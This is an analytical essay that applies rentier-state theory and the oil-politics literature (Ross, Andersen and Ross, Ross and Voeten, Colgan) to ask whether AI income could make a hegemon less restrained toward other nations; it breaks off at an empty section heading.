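# Rentier-state theory and the foreign policy of an AI-rich hegemon

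## What rentier-state theory says and how well it holds

Rentier-state theory is the long-established claim in political science that a government funded by oil income rather than taxes has less reason to answer to its citizens. By the same logic, income from advanced AI might make a hegemon (a state strong enough to set most of the rules for how other states deal with one another) less dependent on other nations, and so remove much of its reason to treat them well.

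Rentier-state theory is narrower than its popular version, and scholars have disputed the statistical evidence since 2001. Both points affect how much the claim about oil can support the claim about hegemons.

### Rent, and who pays it

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or asset in use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to extract. Most of the remaining $60 is rent, because the owner would have kept pumping for far less. A bakery on a street full of bakeries earns hardly any rent, because a modest fall in revenue would close it.

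A rentier state lives largely on rents. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reports that economists in the early twentieth century used the term for European powers that lent money to governments outside Europe. Its modern meaning comes from Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 work on Iran, which applied it to states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in a 1987 volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his version, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it while everyone else distributes or spends it.

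These conditions exclude the money that Egyptians and Yemenis working abroad send home, because it comes from outside the country but goes to private individuals rather than the state. They also exclude farm exports, which yield little rent and employ many people. Copper can qualify, and so can income unrelated to mining. Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, counts five sources of rent in the region: oil and gas, the returns on sovereign wealth funds, trade routes such as the Suez Canal, foreign aid, and land sales. Jordan qualifies because of aid. The United States has pledged it $1.45 billion a year from 2023 through 2029, roughly 3 percent of Jordan's GDP. This is a broad use of the concept (it also covers Egypt's $35 billion sale of a stretch of coast in 2024), and Ross was already complaining in 2001 that scholars had stretched it too far. But the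 longer list helps with AI because it shows that rent need not come from extracting natural resources.

A classic rentier state can do without its citizens' money because foreign customers pay it instead. Kuwait's rulers need no income tax from Kuwaitis so long as refiners in Asia and Europe buy Kuwaiti crude. The rulers' financial independence from their citizens therefore depends on foreign buyers, and anyone who applies the theory to relations between states has to explain what takes the place of those buyers.

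### How taxpayers get a say

The domestic argument begins with a ruler who has an army to pay and no oil, so he must tax his subjects. They can resist by hiding grain, under-reporting sales, moving silver out of reach, or revolting. Collecting by force requires collectors and soldiers, who must also be paid, so beyond some point extra pressure brings in very little. People hand over more, with less trouble, when they have agreed to a tax and can see where the money goes. A ruler who needs that extra revenue therefore has a reason to offer something in exchange, such as an assembly that votes on taxes, courts that protect property, and eventually a wider franchise.

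If a king needs 100 to get through a war but can take only 60 by force, his subjects have leverage because he needs them to give him the other 40. If he then acquires a mine that yields 40 a year, they lose that leverage, even though they can hide their grain as well as before.

Historians' work on taxation and representation is mostly about early modern England and France, where, in Ross's summary of the literature, demands for representation grew out of the sovereign's attempts to raise taxes. Scholars of the Middle East made the converse argument that a government with enough oil revenue taxes lightly or not at all, and a public that pays little tax is slower to ask how the money is spent. Kuwait and Qatar fit this argument. Jill Crystal found that oil made their governments less accountable to the old merchant class. Jordan seems to fit too. Laurie Brand argued that pressure for political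 representation rose there when foreign aid and remittances fell in the 1980s.

Writing in 1994, John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for the money. Predatory taxes had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts had not turned into pressure for democracy. I think his objection applies specifically to the theory's claim that taxation leads people to demand accountability.

 

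When taxpayers resist, a ruler can crush them, buy them off or give up on the tax. Taxpayers in western Europe demanded parliaments and got them under particular conditions, and taxation alone does not produce that outcome.

### Most rentier states pay their citizens off

Rentier-state theory mostly predicts that a government will provide for its citizens even when it doesn't need their money. People who have no taxes to withhold can still protest in the streets, and rulers can use oil money to placate them.

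Iraq is close to a textbook case. By Daoud's figures, oil makes up 97 percent of its exports and about 90 percent of state income, and the government employs around 40 percent of the workforce at twice what private employers pay. He regards these jobs as a blunt way of distributing oil money. In the Gulf monarchies, taxes bring in less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies and more than 15 percent in emerging ones. Saudi and Kuwaiti citizens get public services and often a public job, pay very little tax, and have little political say.

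Writers who borrow the theory often miss this. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for taxing the use of AI models and state that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Much of the research tried to explain why the high-income Arab states had grown rich without becoming democratic.

People in some oil-rich states do live in misery, though. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare spending in oil states, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, when long-serving autocrats took charge. In Oman, deaths among small children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.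 Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to hoard by default and to share when they judge that their survival depends on it. On their account, a ruler's generosity depends on the threat people could pose to the regime and hardly at all on what they could produce for it.

Daoud notes that when Gulf governments introduced taxes, they presented them as a way of getting money back from foreigners. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, promised that the proceeds would go to citizens' schools, health care and salaries, and Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for expatriates alone. In the Gulf bargain, foreigners pay rather than benefit, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a hegemon made rich by AI would buy off other nations the way Gulf rulers buy off their own people. However, a foreign government with an army can make stronger threats than a migrant worker can.

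### The statistical evidence

For thirty years after Mahdavy the theory rested mainly on case studies of the Middle East, a poor place to test it. Nearly every government there was authoritarian, with oil or without. Ross widened the comparison to 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 yearly observations and this equation:

Democracy(i, t) = a + b₁·Oil(i, t−5) + b₂·Minerals(i, t−5) + b₃·log Income(i, t−5) + b₄·Islam(i) + b₅·OECD(i) + b₆·Democracy(i, t−5) + year effects

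Here i is a country and t a year. Democracy runs from 0 to 10. Oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Minerals is the same for ores and metals. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD indicates whether a country is one of the older members of that group of rich industrial countries. The five-year delay makes it more likely that oil is affecting politics than the reverse. Because the equation includes past democracy as a predictor, it measures change over five years.

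Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035. On this estimate, a country whose fuel exports came to 45 percent of GDP, roughly the position of Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, would lose around 1.5 points out of 10. The predicted loss is largest in poor countries. If a new field in a country of 20 million people exports $10 billion of oil a year, the predicted loss after five years is 0.93 points if income was $800 a head before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such harmful effect, as a theory about rent, rather than commodities in general, would predict.

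Ross proposed three possible explanations for why oil has this effect. In the *rentier effect*, the government keeps taxes low, hands out patronage, and uses public money to keep independent groups from forming. In the *repression effect*, it buys stronger security forces. In the *modernization effect*, oil makes a country rich without the schooling and specialized work that elsewhere give people the confidence and bargaining power to press for democracy. To test these explanations, he added measures of each to the equation and checked whether the oil coefficient shrank.

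When Ross added the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by 17 percent. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent. Industrial employment was associated with more democracy, but its link to oil was uncertain, and schooling had no significant effect. The tax result also weakened when Ross measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. The test was crude and used incomplete data, and he presented it as only suggestive. Arguments about AI rely on tax bargaining more than on any other part of the theory, but in this study, the best known on the subject, it explains only about a sixth of oil's effect.

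A footnote in the same article foreshadowed the next decade of argument. When Ross added country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove the influence of its permanent characteristics, oil was no longer statistically significant. The only variables that were significant were income and past democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on that kind of comparison. Oil states might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their history or institutions. Causation could even run the other way, if badly governed countries develop little besides their oil wells. Comparing Venezuela with its own past might settle whether oil is responsible in a way that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot. They assembled data going back to 1800 and examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Resource wealth and democracy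 moved in opposite directions in eight of them, moved together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data. One of their objections was that Haber and Menaldo had in effect compared oil-reliant states only with their own pasts, without a control group, and concluded that oil did not hinder democracy. Those states did become slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

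The other complaint was that the theory, which is about governments with money of their own, hardly applies to most of those two centuries. Countries produced almost no oil for most of that time. No country produced as much as $100 worth per inhabitant (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, against 49 in 2006. Governments outside the West also did not keep most of the rent until late in the period. A few international companies, the "Seven Sisters", controlled production and shipping and wrote contracts that left the profits with them. A wave of nationalizations followed, peaking between 1973 and 1976. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the government's share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

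Simple counts show the break. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often if "oil producer" means a country that produces at least $500 of oil per head. Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change after 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's regression, with fixed effects included, and found that it shifted against democracy.

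The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because it depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. In the version of the model that Andersen and Ross prefer, a rise in oil income of $2,618 per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the break falls in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it falls in 1984. It is hard to pick one year, since nationalization took years and came at different times in different places. Andersen and Ross also concede that they lack good enough data on nationalization to prove that it caused the break.

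Later work supports their finding. Lall reanalyzed the data in dispute using a method that fills gaps with several statistical estimates instead of discarding incomplete records. He also found the negative relationship, but only after the nationalizations. Whether the theory applies therefore seems to depend on who collects the rent. That is a problem for applying it to AI, whose profits go first to private companies.

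### Why Norway stayed democratic

In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of its GDP, more than the 12 percent that Ross lists for Iran in 1983. Democracy shows no sign of damage in Norway, Britain or the United States.

The usual explanation is that Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil wealth. When it struck oil in quantity in 1969, it had had parliamentary government for 85 years and universal suffrage for more than fifty, along with competing parties, working courts and a public used to paying taxes. The cabinet that decided what to do with the windfall answered to an elected parliament, so it could hardly use the money to escape elections. Venezuela, by contrast, was a major oil producer decades before its elected governments took hold in 1958, and its democracy has not lasted.

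Two countries are weak evidence, and Norway was already rich as well as democratic before it had oil, so Ross's equation would predict a small effect there based on Norway's income alone. But Andersen and Ross cite other research that supports the emphasis on institutions: oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but, on average, has no effect on existing democracies.

This narrows the theory considerably. Oil seems to help autocracies survive, but there is little evidence that it weakens accountability where it already exists. Yet that weakening is the worry about an AI-rich hegemon, which already trades under agreed rules and belongs to alliances but might stop bothering with them. It is doubtful that international commitments could constrain it as Norway's constitution constrained Norwegian governments, since other nations cannot vote it out of office.

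### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Writers on AI have mostly applied the theory to domestic politics. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave this version its best-known name, the "intelligence curse", in 2025. They argue that governments built schools, roads and honest courts largely because productive citizens repaid the investment, and that companies pay good wages because they need skilled staff. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply than people can, the returns come from AI, and spending on people stops paying for itself. This shift would show up in the make-up of public revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of public revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 percent in the United States, so both are still far from resembling a petrostate, a state whose economy or exports depend on oil and gas.

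The mechanism is a fair extension of the theory. The accompanying forecast, of a few very rich people and mass poverty for the rest, treats Equatorial Guinea as the typical case and Oman and Norway as exceptions. The history of oil states better supports a milder but still unpleasant prediction, in which citizens are comfortable and politically powerless. Drago does acknowledge that Norway may offer part of the solution.

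*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that elections may do less to keep governments in line than the state's dependence on its citizens as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. Oil replaces only the taxes. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on the military but still fell in 1979, after oil workers had gone on strike and soldiers had begun to desert. AI might replace citizens in all these roles, and a government that used it to do so would depend less on its population than any oil monarchy has.

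Kulveit and colleagues also warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would meet people's basic needs but weaken their political position. Because money would flow from the state to its citizens, the state would gain leverage over them and they would lose the leverage they once had. The Gulf monarchies fit that description fairly well.

The oil evidence bears only on the loss of taxpayers' leverage, and only in part. The claims about automated officials and soldiers rest on reasoning, because no state has yet had either on the necessary scale. Norway is also some evidence against both arguments. Where elections and courts work, voters could lay claim to AI revenue before governments stop needing voters. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that AI may weaken elections and courts too, which oil did not do in Norway.

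### The same chain between states

The international version of the theory replaces the ruler with a hegemon and the taxpayers with other nations. The hegemon wants things from abroad, such as customers, minerals, military bases and skilled migrants, and other nations can refuse to provide them or demand more in return. To keep them willing, the hegemon practices restraint, which here means accepting binding rules, trading on agreed terms, and not using force or threats to take what others have. AI rents, the profits above a competitive return that come from controlling advanced AI, might weaken this reason for restraint by making the hegemon less dependent on other nations, as resource income makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers.

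Foreign customers complicate the analogy. A hegemon that earns its living by selling AI services abroad resembles Kuwait, so it still depends on other nations as its market. The real counterpart of a ruler without taxpayers is a hegemon whose AI and machines make nearly everything it wants at home. Such a state draws little or no rent from foreigners, so it meets neither Mahdavy's nor Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. The simpler underlying idea still applies, that the powerful make concessions to those whose cooperation they need. The table sets the two chains side by side.

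| Link | A government with oil and its citizens | A hegemon with AI and other nations |
|---|---|---|
| What the stronger side needs | Tax revenue | Buyers, suppliers, allies, foreign workers |
| How the weaker side can refuse | Hiding income, resisting collection, revolt | Withholding trade, bases, minerals or support |
| What it gets in return | A say in government | Restraint |
| What removes the need | Rents from foreign buyers, once the state itself collects them | AI that replaces foreign goods and labor; selling AI abroad leaves the need for buyers |
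| What should follow | Less accountability, often with generous payments to citizens | Less reason for restraint; payments only to nations that can still threaten or obstruct |
| What can block it | Institutions older than the oil | Commitments older than the AI, if they bind without voters to enforce them |

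## Why oil exporters join fewer binding international institutions

In *Oil and International Cooperation* (2015), Ross and Voeten found that the more a country's exports consist of oil and gas, the fewer demanding international organizations it joins and the less willing it is to accept the authority of international courts. This is surprising because oil exporters depend on foreign buyers, and many also rely on foreign finance and workers, so they have a stake in the treaties, courts and trade bodies that keep commerce moving.

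Ross and Voeten's study is the closest existing test of whether rentier-state logic applies between states. Kuwait needs foreign buyers, but in Ross and Voeten's account, those buyers need oil badly enough that an exporter can sell to them without promising much in return.

### What a government gets for its promises

A state that joins an international organization or signs a treaty gives up some freedom of action, which political scientists call the sovereignty cost. A government that accepts the rulings of a trade court, for example, can't raise a tariff whenever a domestic industry asks for one. Governments accept this loss because they get benefits in return. Ross and Voeten focus on two economic benefits, foreign investment and access to foreign markets.

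Oil exporters can be expected to avoid demanding international organizations without being especially reluctant to join undemanding ones. Suppose a government values the freedom it would lose by joining a trade body at 5, and the foreign investment and new exports it would gain at 4 each. It joins, because the gains outweigh the loss. If the same country had oil, most of the investors and customers would come anyway, so membership would add only 1 of each and the government would stay out. It would still join a discussion forum that reduced its freedom by only 1.

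OPEC fits this prediction. Twelve of the 37 net oil exporters that Ross and Voeten count are members. OPEC sets export quotas but rarely enforces them, and Jeff Colgan, who studies the politics of oil, found that the quotas had no measurable effect on what members exported. OPEC may still have some influence, according to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, because a state that has settled on pumping less oil may feel less pressure to attract investors. Such influence would fall well short of a binding rule.

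### Investors who come anyway

A company that builds a factory abroad can't easily move it. After the company has invested, the host government may raise taxes, rewrite the contract or seize the factory, and investors who foresee this stay away. The government can reassure them by agreeing in advance to obey a neutral arbitrator.

Oil investors need less reassurance, partly because their own governments want secure supplies and will back risky ventures to get them. In the 2000s, Sudan was fighting an insurgency in its south and was under UN sanctions over the massacres in Darfur, as well as separate US sanctions. State companies from China, India and Malaysia still invested heavily in Sudanese oil, and production tripled.

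Oil profits can also be high enough to justify the risk of expropriation. Between 2004 and 2011, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela expropriated 1,087 private companies. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, which had lost major oil businesses, went to arbitration over the compensation. When the arbitrators ruled for ExxonMobil, Venezuela vowed to ignore the ruling, and it later left the World Bank's arbitration body. Yet in 2011 Venezuela received major new oil investments from private as well as state-backed firms.

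Investors outside the oil industry are harder to attract, but an oil exporter has less use for them. Large oil exports push up wages and the exchange rate, which makes the country's other goods too expensive to sell abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease. Harding and Venables estimated that each extra dollar of resource revenue goes with a fall of 75 cents in other exports. If the government still wants a cement plant, it can pay for one with oil income or borrow against that income.

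### Buyers who leave their markets open

The argument about market access goes back to *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. They pointed out that two countries can trade a great deal without depending on each other. A country that imports all its oil depends more on its suppliers than one that spends the same amount on imported furs, jewelry and perfume, because people can do without luxuries. Keohane and Nye used "interdependence" only for relationships that would hurt both sides if they ended. In asymmetrical dependence, ending the relationship would hurt both sides, but one much more than the other.

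Ross and Voeten treat oil importers as the weaker side because cars, ships and aircraft need fuel continuously, there are no ready substitutes, and countries find it hard to store much of it. This is truer of importers as a group than of one importer dealing with one exporter. Iraq, for example, would suffer more from losing all its customers than most of them would from replacing Iraqi crude with Saudi. But the mechanism works without Iraq threatening anyone, because importers already want to let its oil in.

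In trade agreements, countries usually lower their tariffs in exchange for lower tariffs on their own exports. Petroleum already enters countries duty-free more often than any other group of products, according to World Trade Organization data that Ross and Voeten cite, so importers have little to offer oil exporters in return for lower tariffs. The economist Anthony Venables reached the same conclusion with a two-country model, in which the resource-poor country gains from a trade agreement but the resource-rich one, which already faces few barriers, does not.

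Dutch disease also gives the exporter a domestic reason not to join. A strong currency makes imports cheap, so factory owners and their workers press the government for protection.

Keohane and Nye's distinction implies that countries that depend on imported oil should be more cooperative than average. Ross later said they do tend to be, in a discussion hosted by Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

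### What the regressions found

Ross and Voeten collected data on up to 177 countries from 1970 to 2006 (2005 for memberships). In their simplest model, written out, a country's cooperation in a given year is:

Cooperation(i, t) = aᵢ + cₜ + b·Oil share(i, t)

Oil share is net oil and gas exports as a fraction of all exports, so it runs from 0 to 1. aᵢ is the country fixed effect, and cₜ absorbs whatever affected all countries in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War. The estimate of b therefore comes from changes within countries, mostly those whose dependence on oil rose or fell. Kuwait contributes little because it depended heavily on oil exports throughout.

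Ross and Voeten's main outcome is the number of intergovernmental organizations a country belongs to. Earlier researchers had sorted these organizations by how much they require of members. Some exist only on paper or have no power to compel members. Others can make binding decisions, and a few, such as the European Union, can put real pressure on members. Ross and Voeten classify the last two kinds as costly organizations. They also use a 0-to-100 index of how far a country accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of international courts, and a broader index that combines memberships, treaties, embassies and UN missions.

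| Outcome | Average | Change if oil goes from none to all of a country's exports | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberships in organizations that demand little | 19.2 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Memberships in costly organizations | 30.7 | −0.91 | 0.34 |
| Acceptance of international courts | 26.7 | −7.34 | 1.28 |
| Broad index of political engagement | 48.8 | −6.27 | 1.12 |

As predicted, oil made no detectable difference to undemanding memberships but reduced every other outcome measured, by amounts well outside the margin of error. The result holds after controlling for income, population, democracy and total trade. It also holds with country fixed effects, unlike Ross's 2001 finding on democracy.

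Domestic oil production worth less than about $100 per person, usually too little to export, had no effect on membership. This is consistent with the idea that exporting oil, rather than merely having it, makes countries less likely to join.

The effect on memberships is small, however. A country that went from exporting no oil to exporting only oil would belong to about one fewer costly organization, out of an average of 31. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation in oil exports is associated with 0.28 fewer memberships, while the same increase in democracy is associated with 0.25 more. Oil therefore matters about as much as democracy, the factor that scholars of international organizations stress most.

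The result for courts is larger. The same rise in oil exports, about 28 percentage points, implies a fall of about 2 points in acceptance of international courts, which is nearly 8 percent of the average score, compared with 1 percent for memberships. If oil frees governments from the need to make promises, one would expect the effect to be clearest where a foreign judge can hold them to those promises.

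Ross and Voeten also ran a version that divides countries into major oil exporters, with at least half their exports in oil and gas, and everyone else. There were 27 major exporters in 2010. Being a major exporter was associated with 0.92 fewer memberships in demanding organizations, while being a democracy was associated with only 0.36 more. But major exporters also joined 0.79 fewer undemanding organizations, which the theory doesn't predict. Ross and Voeten note that this result does not hold across their other models, but it leaves some doubt about whether sovereignty costs fully explain why oil exporters stay out.

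Ross and Voeten's results for non-fuel exports matter more for an AI-rich hegemon than their results for fuel. Political scientists have long claimed that trade makes states cooperate, but recent studies had mostly not found that countries that trade more join more organizations. Ross and Voeten suspected that these studies had combined two opposite effects, so they separated fuel from other exports. Growth in non-fuel exports was associated with more memberships in demanding organizations and more acceptance of international courts, while fuel exports were associated with less cooperation. Countries that traded more relative to GDP also made more binding commitments, but only if they had little oil.

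A government can trade heavily and still see little reason to join binding institutions. Its willingness seems to depend on whether it needs something its partners might otherwise refuse, such as capital or an open market. A hegemon selling AI services that other countries couldn't do without might be in much the same position as an oil exporter, even though it would still need customers, unlike a self-sufficient hegemon.

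### Investment treaties and trade barriers

Ross and Voeten had little data to test their two explanations, and they call the evidence only suggestive. Their better test uses bilateral investment treaties, which protect people and companies from a "home" country when they invest in a "host" country. Some treaties let an investor take the host government to the World Bank's arbitration center, whose rulings are public and closely watched. Allee and Peinhardt had scored about a thousand treaties, giving a 0 if the treaty did not mention the center, a 1 if the center was one option among several, and a 2 if it was the only place for international arbitration.

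Hosts that depended on oil exports agreed to weaker arbitration clauses. When the partner was not a major oil exporter, a host that exported only oil had roughly 40 percent lower odds of accepting a stronger clause than one that exported no oil (coefficient −0.48). Oil exporters showed no significant reluctance to accept the same clauses when they were the home country and the clause would mostly bind the other side. If their governments simply disliked foreign judges, they would probably avoid the clauses in both roles. When both countries were oil exporters, the host was more likely to accept the arbitration center's authority, perhaps because neither had an advantage over the other.

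The comparison of trade barriers is cruder. It covers 77 countries in 2008 only, and compares each country's restrictions on imports with the restrictions its exports face abroad. Import restrictions were the greater of the two in 22 of the 32 oil producers, but in only 12 of the 45 other countries. However, a country counted as a producer if its oil and gas were worth just $100 per person, so the group includes the United States, New Zealand and Ukraine alongside Saudi Arabia.

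There is stronger evidence that oil itself leads to import barriers. *Oil discoveries and protectionism* (Perez-Sebastian, Raveh and van der Ploeg, 2021) estimates that the discovery of a giant oil field raises a country's average tariff by about 13 percent over ten years, based on 16.2 million tariff rates in 155 countries from 1988 to 2012. The study relies on the timing of discoveries being somewhat random, since governments can't choose when drillers will strike a giant field.

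Most of the tariff increase came before oil production began, and tariffs fell slightly afterwards. This fits only part of Ross and Voeten's account. A country that has not yet sold any oil has no leverage over buyers, so importers' need for its oil can't explain the early rise. Perez-Sebastian and colleagues attribute it to domestic industries that expect the boom to hurt them and have enough political influence to get protection in advance.

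### Countries that changed course

Mexico shows how an oil exporter can turn to international institutions when its oil revenue falls. For years, one scholar wrote, free trade there was "the policy option that dare not speak its name". In the early 1980s, oil prices fell, interest rates rose, and the government badly needed revenue. Between 1985 and 1999, Mexico joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the World Trade Organization that replaced it, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the OECD, and signed more than twenty other economic agreements. Over the same period, oil fell from 80 percent of its exports to 10 percent.

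The timing at the start supports Ross and Voeten, but the fall to 10 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Mexico signed the agreements to increase its other exports. As those grew, oil became a smaller share of the total, regardless of how much oil Mexico produced. Part of the link between oil dependence and cooperation may therefore exist because agreements increase other exports. To address this kind of problem, Ross and Voeten repeated their analysis with oil production per head, which does not depend on what else a country exports, and still found a negative relationship.

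Indonesia long had the least open economy in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and opposed freer trade within it, as did Malaysia, another oil exporter. Several regional trade schemes failed, partly because neither country was enthusiastic about them. After oil prices fell sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, both governments wanted foreign investment and new exports, and in 1992 they agreed to a regional free trade area. Many countries without oil were also opening their economies in those years, so the two cases need to be read alongside the regressions, which control for worldwide trends.

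Venezuela held out longer. When Latin American governments began planning a free trade area in the late 1950s, it refused to take part without protection for its high-cost factories, and it ratified a much weaker version in 1966. It stayed out when Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru agreed on an Andean common market in 1969. It joined in 1973, after the others had granted its industries special treatment. At the time, Venezuelans wrongly believed their oil would soon run out. Membership didn't open the economy much, and over the next three decades Venezuela's average tariff was 40 to 50 percent higher than the Latin American average.

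The Venezuelan government and the state oil company wanted to join the Andean market, but the main business federation blocked them. In this case, oil discouraged membership more by making domestic manufacturers uncompetitive than by making the government feel it didn't need its neighbors.

Norway fits the pattern in its relations with the European Union, though its foreign aid and active diplomacy make it look like an exception. The government applied to join the European Community in 1967, and voters rejected membership in 1972, the year after North Sea production began. The government applied again in 1992, after a decade of low oil prices. By the 1994 referendum, new fields had raised exports to a record, and voters rejected membership again. Moses and Jenssen argue that voters could safely refuse because Europe was never going to shut out Norwegian oil.

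The argument works better for the 1994 vote. In 1972 Norway had barely begun to earn money from oil, so only expected oil income could have swayed voters. That is possible, given Perez-Sebastian and colleagues' findings on tariffs, but two votes are not enough to separate the effect of oil from Norwegians' other reasons for wanting to stay out.

### Politics as a rival explanation

Oil may reduce cooperation partly by keeping countries undemocratic, because democracies join more international organizations and oil helps autocracies survive. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the effect of oil remained when Ross and Voeten held democracy constant.

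*Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017) is a more serious challenge to the idea that economic need drives membership. Davis and Wilf studied how long countries took to apply to the world trade system between 1948 and 2014, and how long their negotiations lasted. Democracies and countries whose alliances and UN votes matched those of existing members applied sooner and got in faster. How much a country traded with the members made no significant difference. If political ties decide who joins even a trade organization, an oil exporter may stay out because it is on poor terms with the members.

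Mexico's history can support either view. The country had nearly finished negotiating entry to the GATT in 1979 when President López Portillo broke off the talks to show independence from the United States. Davis and Wilf rightly treat this as a political decision, but oil revenue also made it easier. Mexico joined in 1986, when oil was funding less of its spending.

Davis and Wilf also point out that existing members recruit friends and keep rivals waiting. China applied to join the GATT in 1986 but entered its successor, the WTO, only in 2001, after members had suspended the talks over the Tiananmen Square massacre. A country may therefore belong to few institutions because other governments dislike it, as well as because it has little interest in joining. Ross and Voeten's main models do not control for alliances or UN voting. Their country effects account for long-standing friendships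 and enmities, but not for a government's turn against the West during an oil boom.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Ross and Voeten's study. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argue more generally that scholars of oil have mistaken a few unusual Middle Eastern cases for a worldwide pattern. Vitalis, Andreasson and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 16-5*, endorse a version of this criticism while discussing Emma Ashford's book on the foreign policies of petrostates, and Andreasson adds that Iraq's behavior is no guide to Norway's. The region is distinctive. According to Global Issues' *Arab Regions Remain the Most Underrepresented in the Global Trade System* (2026), Arab states, including Lebanon and Jordan as well as the big oil exporters, are still on the margins of world trade rules. But when Ross and Voeten dropped fifteen Middle Eastern states from their data,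 the estimated effect of oil on costly memberships grew from −0.88 to −1.28. Andreasson's warning is harder to answer, because an average over all oil exporters may describe few of them well.

More recent work on climate policy suggests that diplomacy can offset some of the effect of oil money. Michael (2025), in *When do oil autocracies formally commit to climate change mitigation?*, compared 33 autocracies that export oil and gas. Those more dependent on this income adopted fewer renewable-energy policies from 2005 to 2019, but the difference disappeared among countries with strong diplomatic ties. Michael argues that a well-connected government has more to lose from a reputation for being uncooperative. The evidence is indirect because she counted domestic policies instead of treaties. A country that earns less from oil also has its own reasons to develop other energy sources.

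### From oil exporters to a hegemon

Membership in international organizations is also a narrow measure of a state's restraint. India and Brazil joined the GATT in 1948 but remained staunchly protectionist, and Venezuela kept its high tariffs as a member of the Andean market. Norway's refusal to join the European Union harmed nobody. Ross and Voeten suspect that freedom from economic pressure also helps explain why Russia, Iran and Venezuela so often break international norms, but their regressions don't test this, and the link between oil and armed conflict needs separate evidence. Their study shows that governments avoid binding rules, not that they take what belongs to others.

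None of these countries was a hegemon living on oil. Hendrix calls Russia the only petrostate with the standing of a major power, but Russia does not set most international rules. In Ross and Voeten's theory, governments accept outside authority to reassure doubtful investors and to open markets that others control. A hegemon has less need to do either, with or without AI, and it can shape the rules to suit itself. Davis and Wilf point out that the trade system developed under American leadership and that Washington used it to hold its alliances together during the Cold War. Even if AI income removed the economic reason for membership, that would not by itself remove this strategic reason.

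## Oil wealth, war and the purchase of foreign support

Oil income can also change a government's foreign policy through domestic politics. A leader who pays his supporters out of oil money is hard to remove, so he may survive a failed war that would bring down most leaders, and he has less reason to avoid war. Jeff Colgan calls the result "petro-aggression". Even a state that badly needs foreign customers may take risks abroad if its leader feels secure in office.

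### How oil money protects a leader from failure

Suppose a leader thinks an attack on a neighbor has a 40 percent chance of failing. If failure would give his opponents a 60 percent chance of removing him, attacking gives him a 24 percent risk of losing office. If he has enough oil money to buy off generals, pay public employees and fund the secret police, failure might give them only a 10 percent chance. His risk then falls to 4 percent, although the war is just as likely to fail and would kill as many people.

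Saddam Hussein is the main example in Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* (2013). He led Iraq into an eight-year war with Iran that gained almost nothing, then invaded Kuwait and lost. Iraqis did not remove him after either failure, and he fell only when a foreign army invaded in 2003. Ayatollah Khomeini kept the war with Iraq going for six years after Iraq had offered to negotiate. He faced strong opposition at home for this, but he isolated his critics and stayed in power. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) reported no evidence that any leader of a petrostate had ever lost power because of foreign adventures.

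Oil money also buys weapons, and petrostates spend a larger share of GDP on their armed forces than other countries do. But oil gives governments reasons to keep the peace. War can stop exports, and other countries can freeze an exporter's overseas assets, as the United States did to Iran during the embassy hostage crisis. Customers may also switch to other fuels permanently. After the 1970s, Western countries almost stopped burning oil to make electricity. Hugo Chávez often threatened to cut off oil sales to the United States but never did, most likely because his government needed the money.

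In Colgan's theory, the balance between these effects depends on what the leader wants. A cautious leader has little use for the freedom to fail and a lot to lose from disrupted exports, while an ambitious one will use that freedom. He expects ambitious leaders to be most common after revolutions, because people who seize power by force tend to tolerate risk and because revolutions remove the institutions that might have restrained a leader.

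### What Colgan's data show

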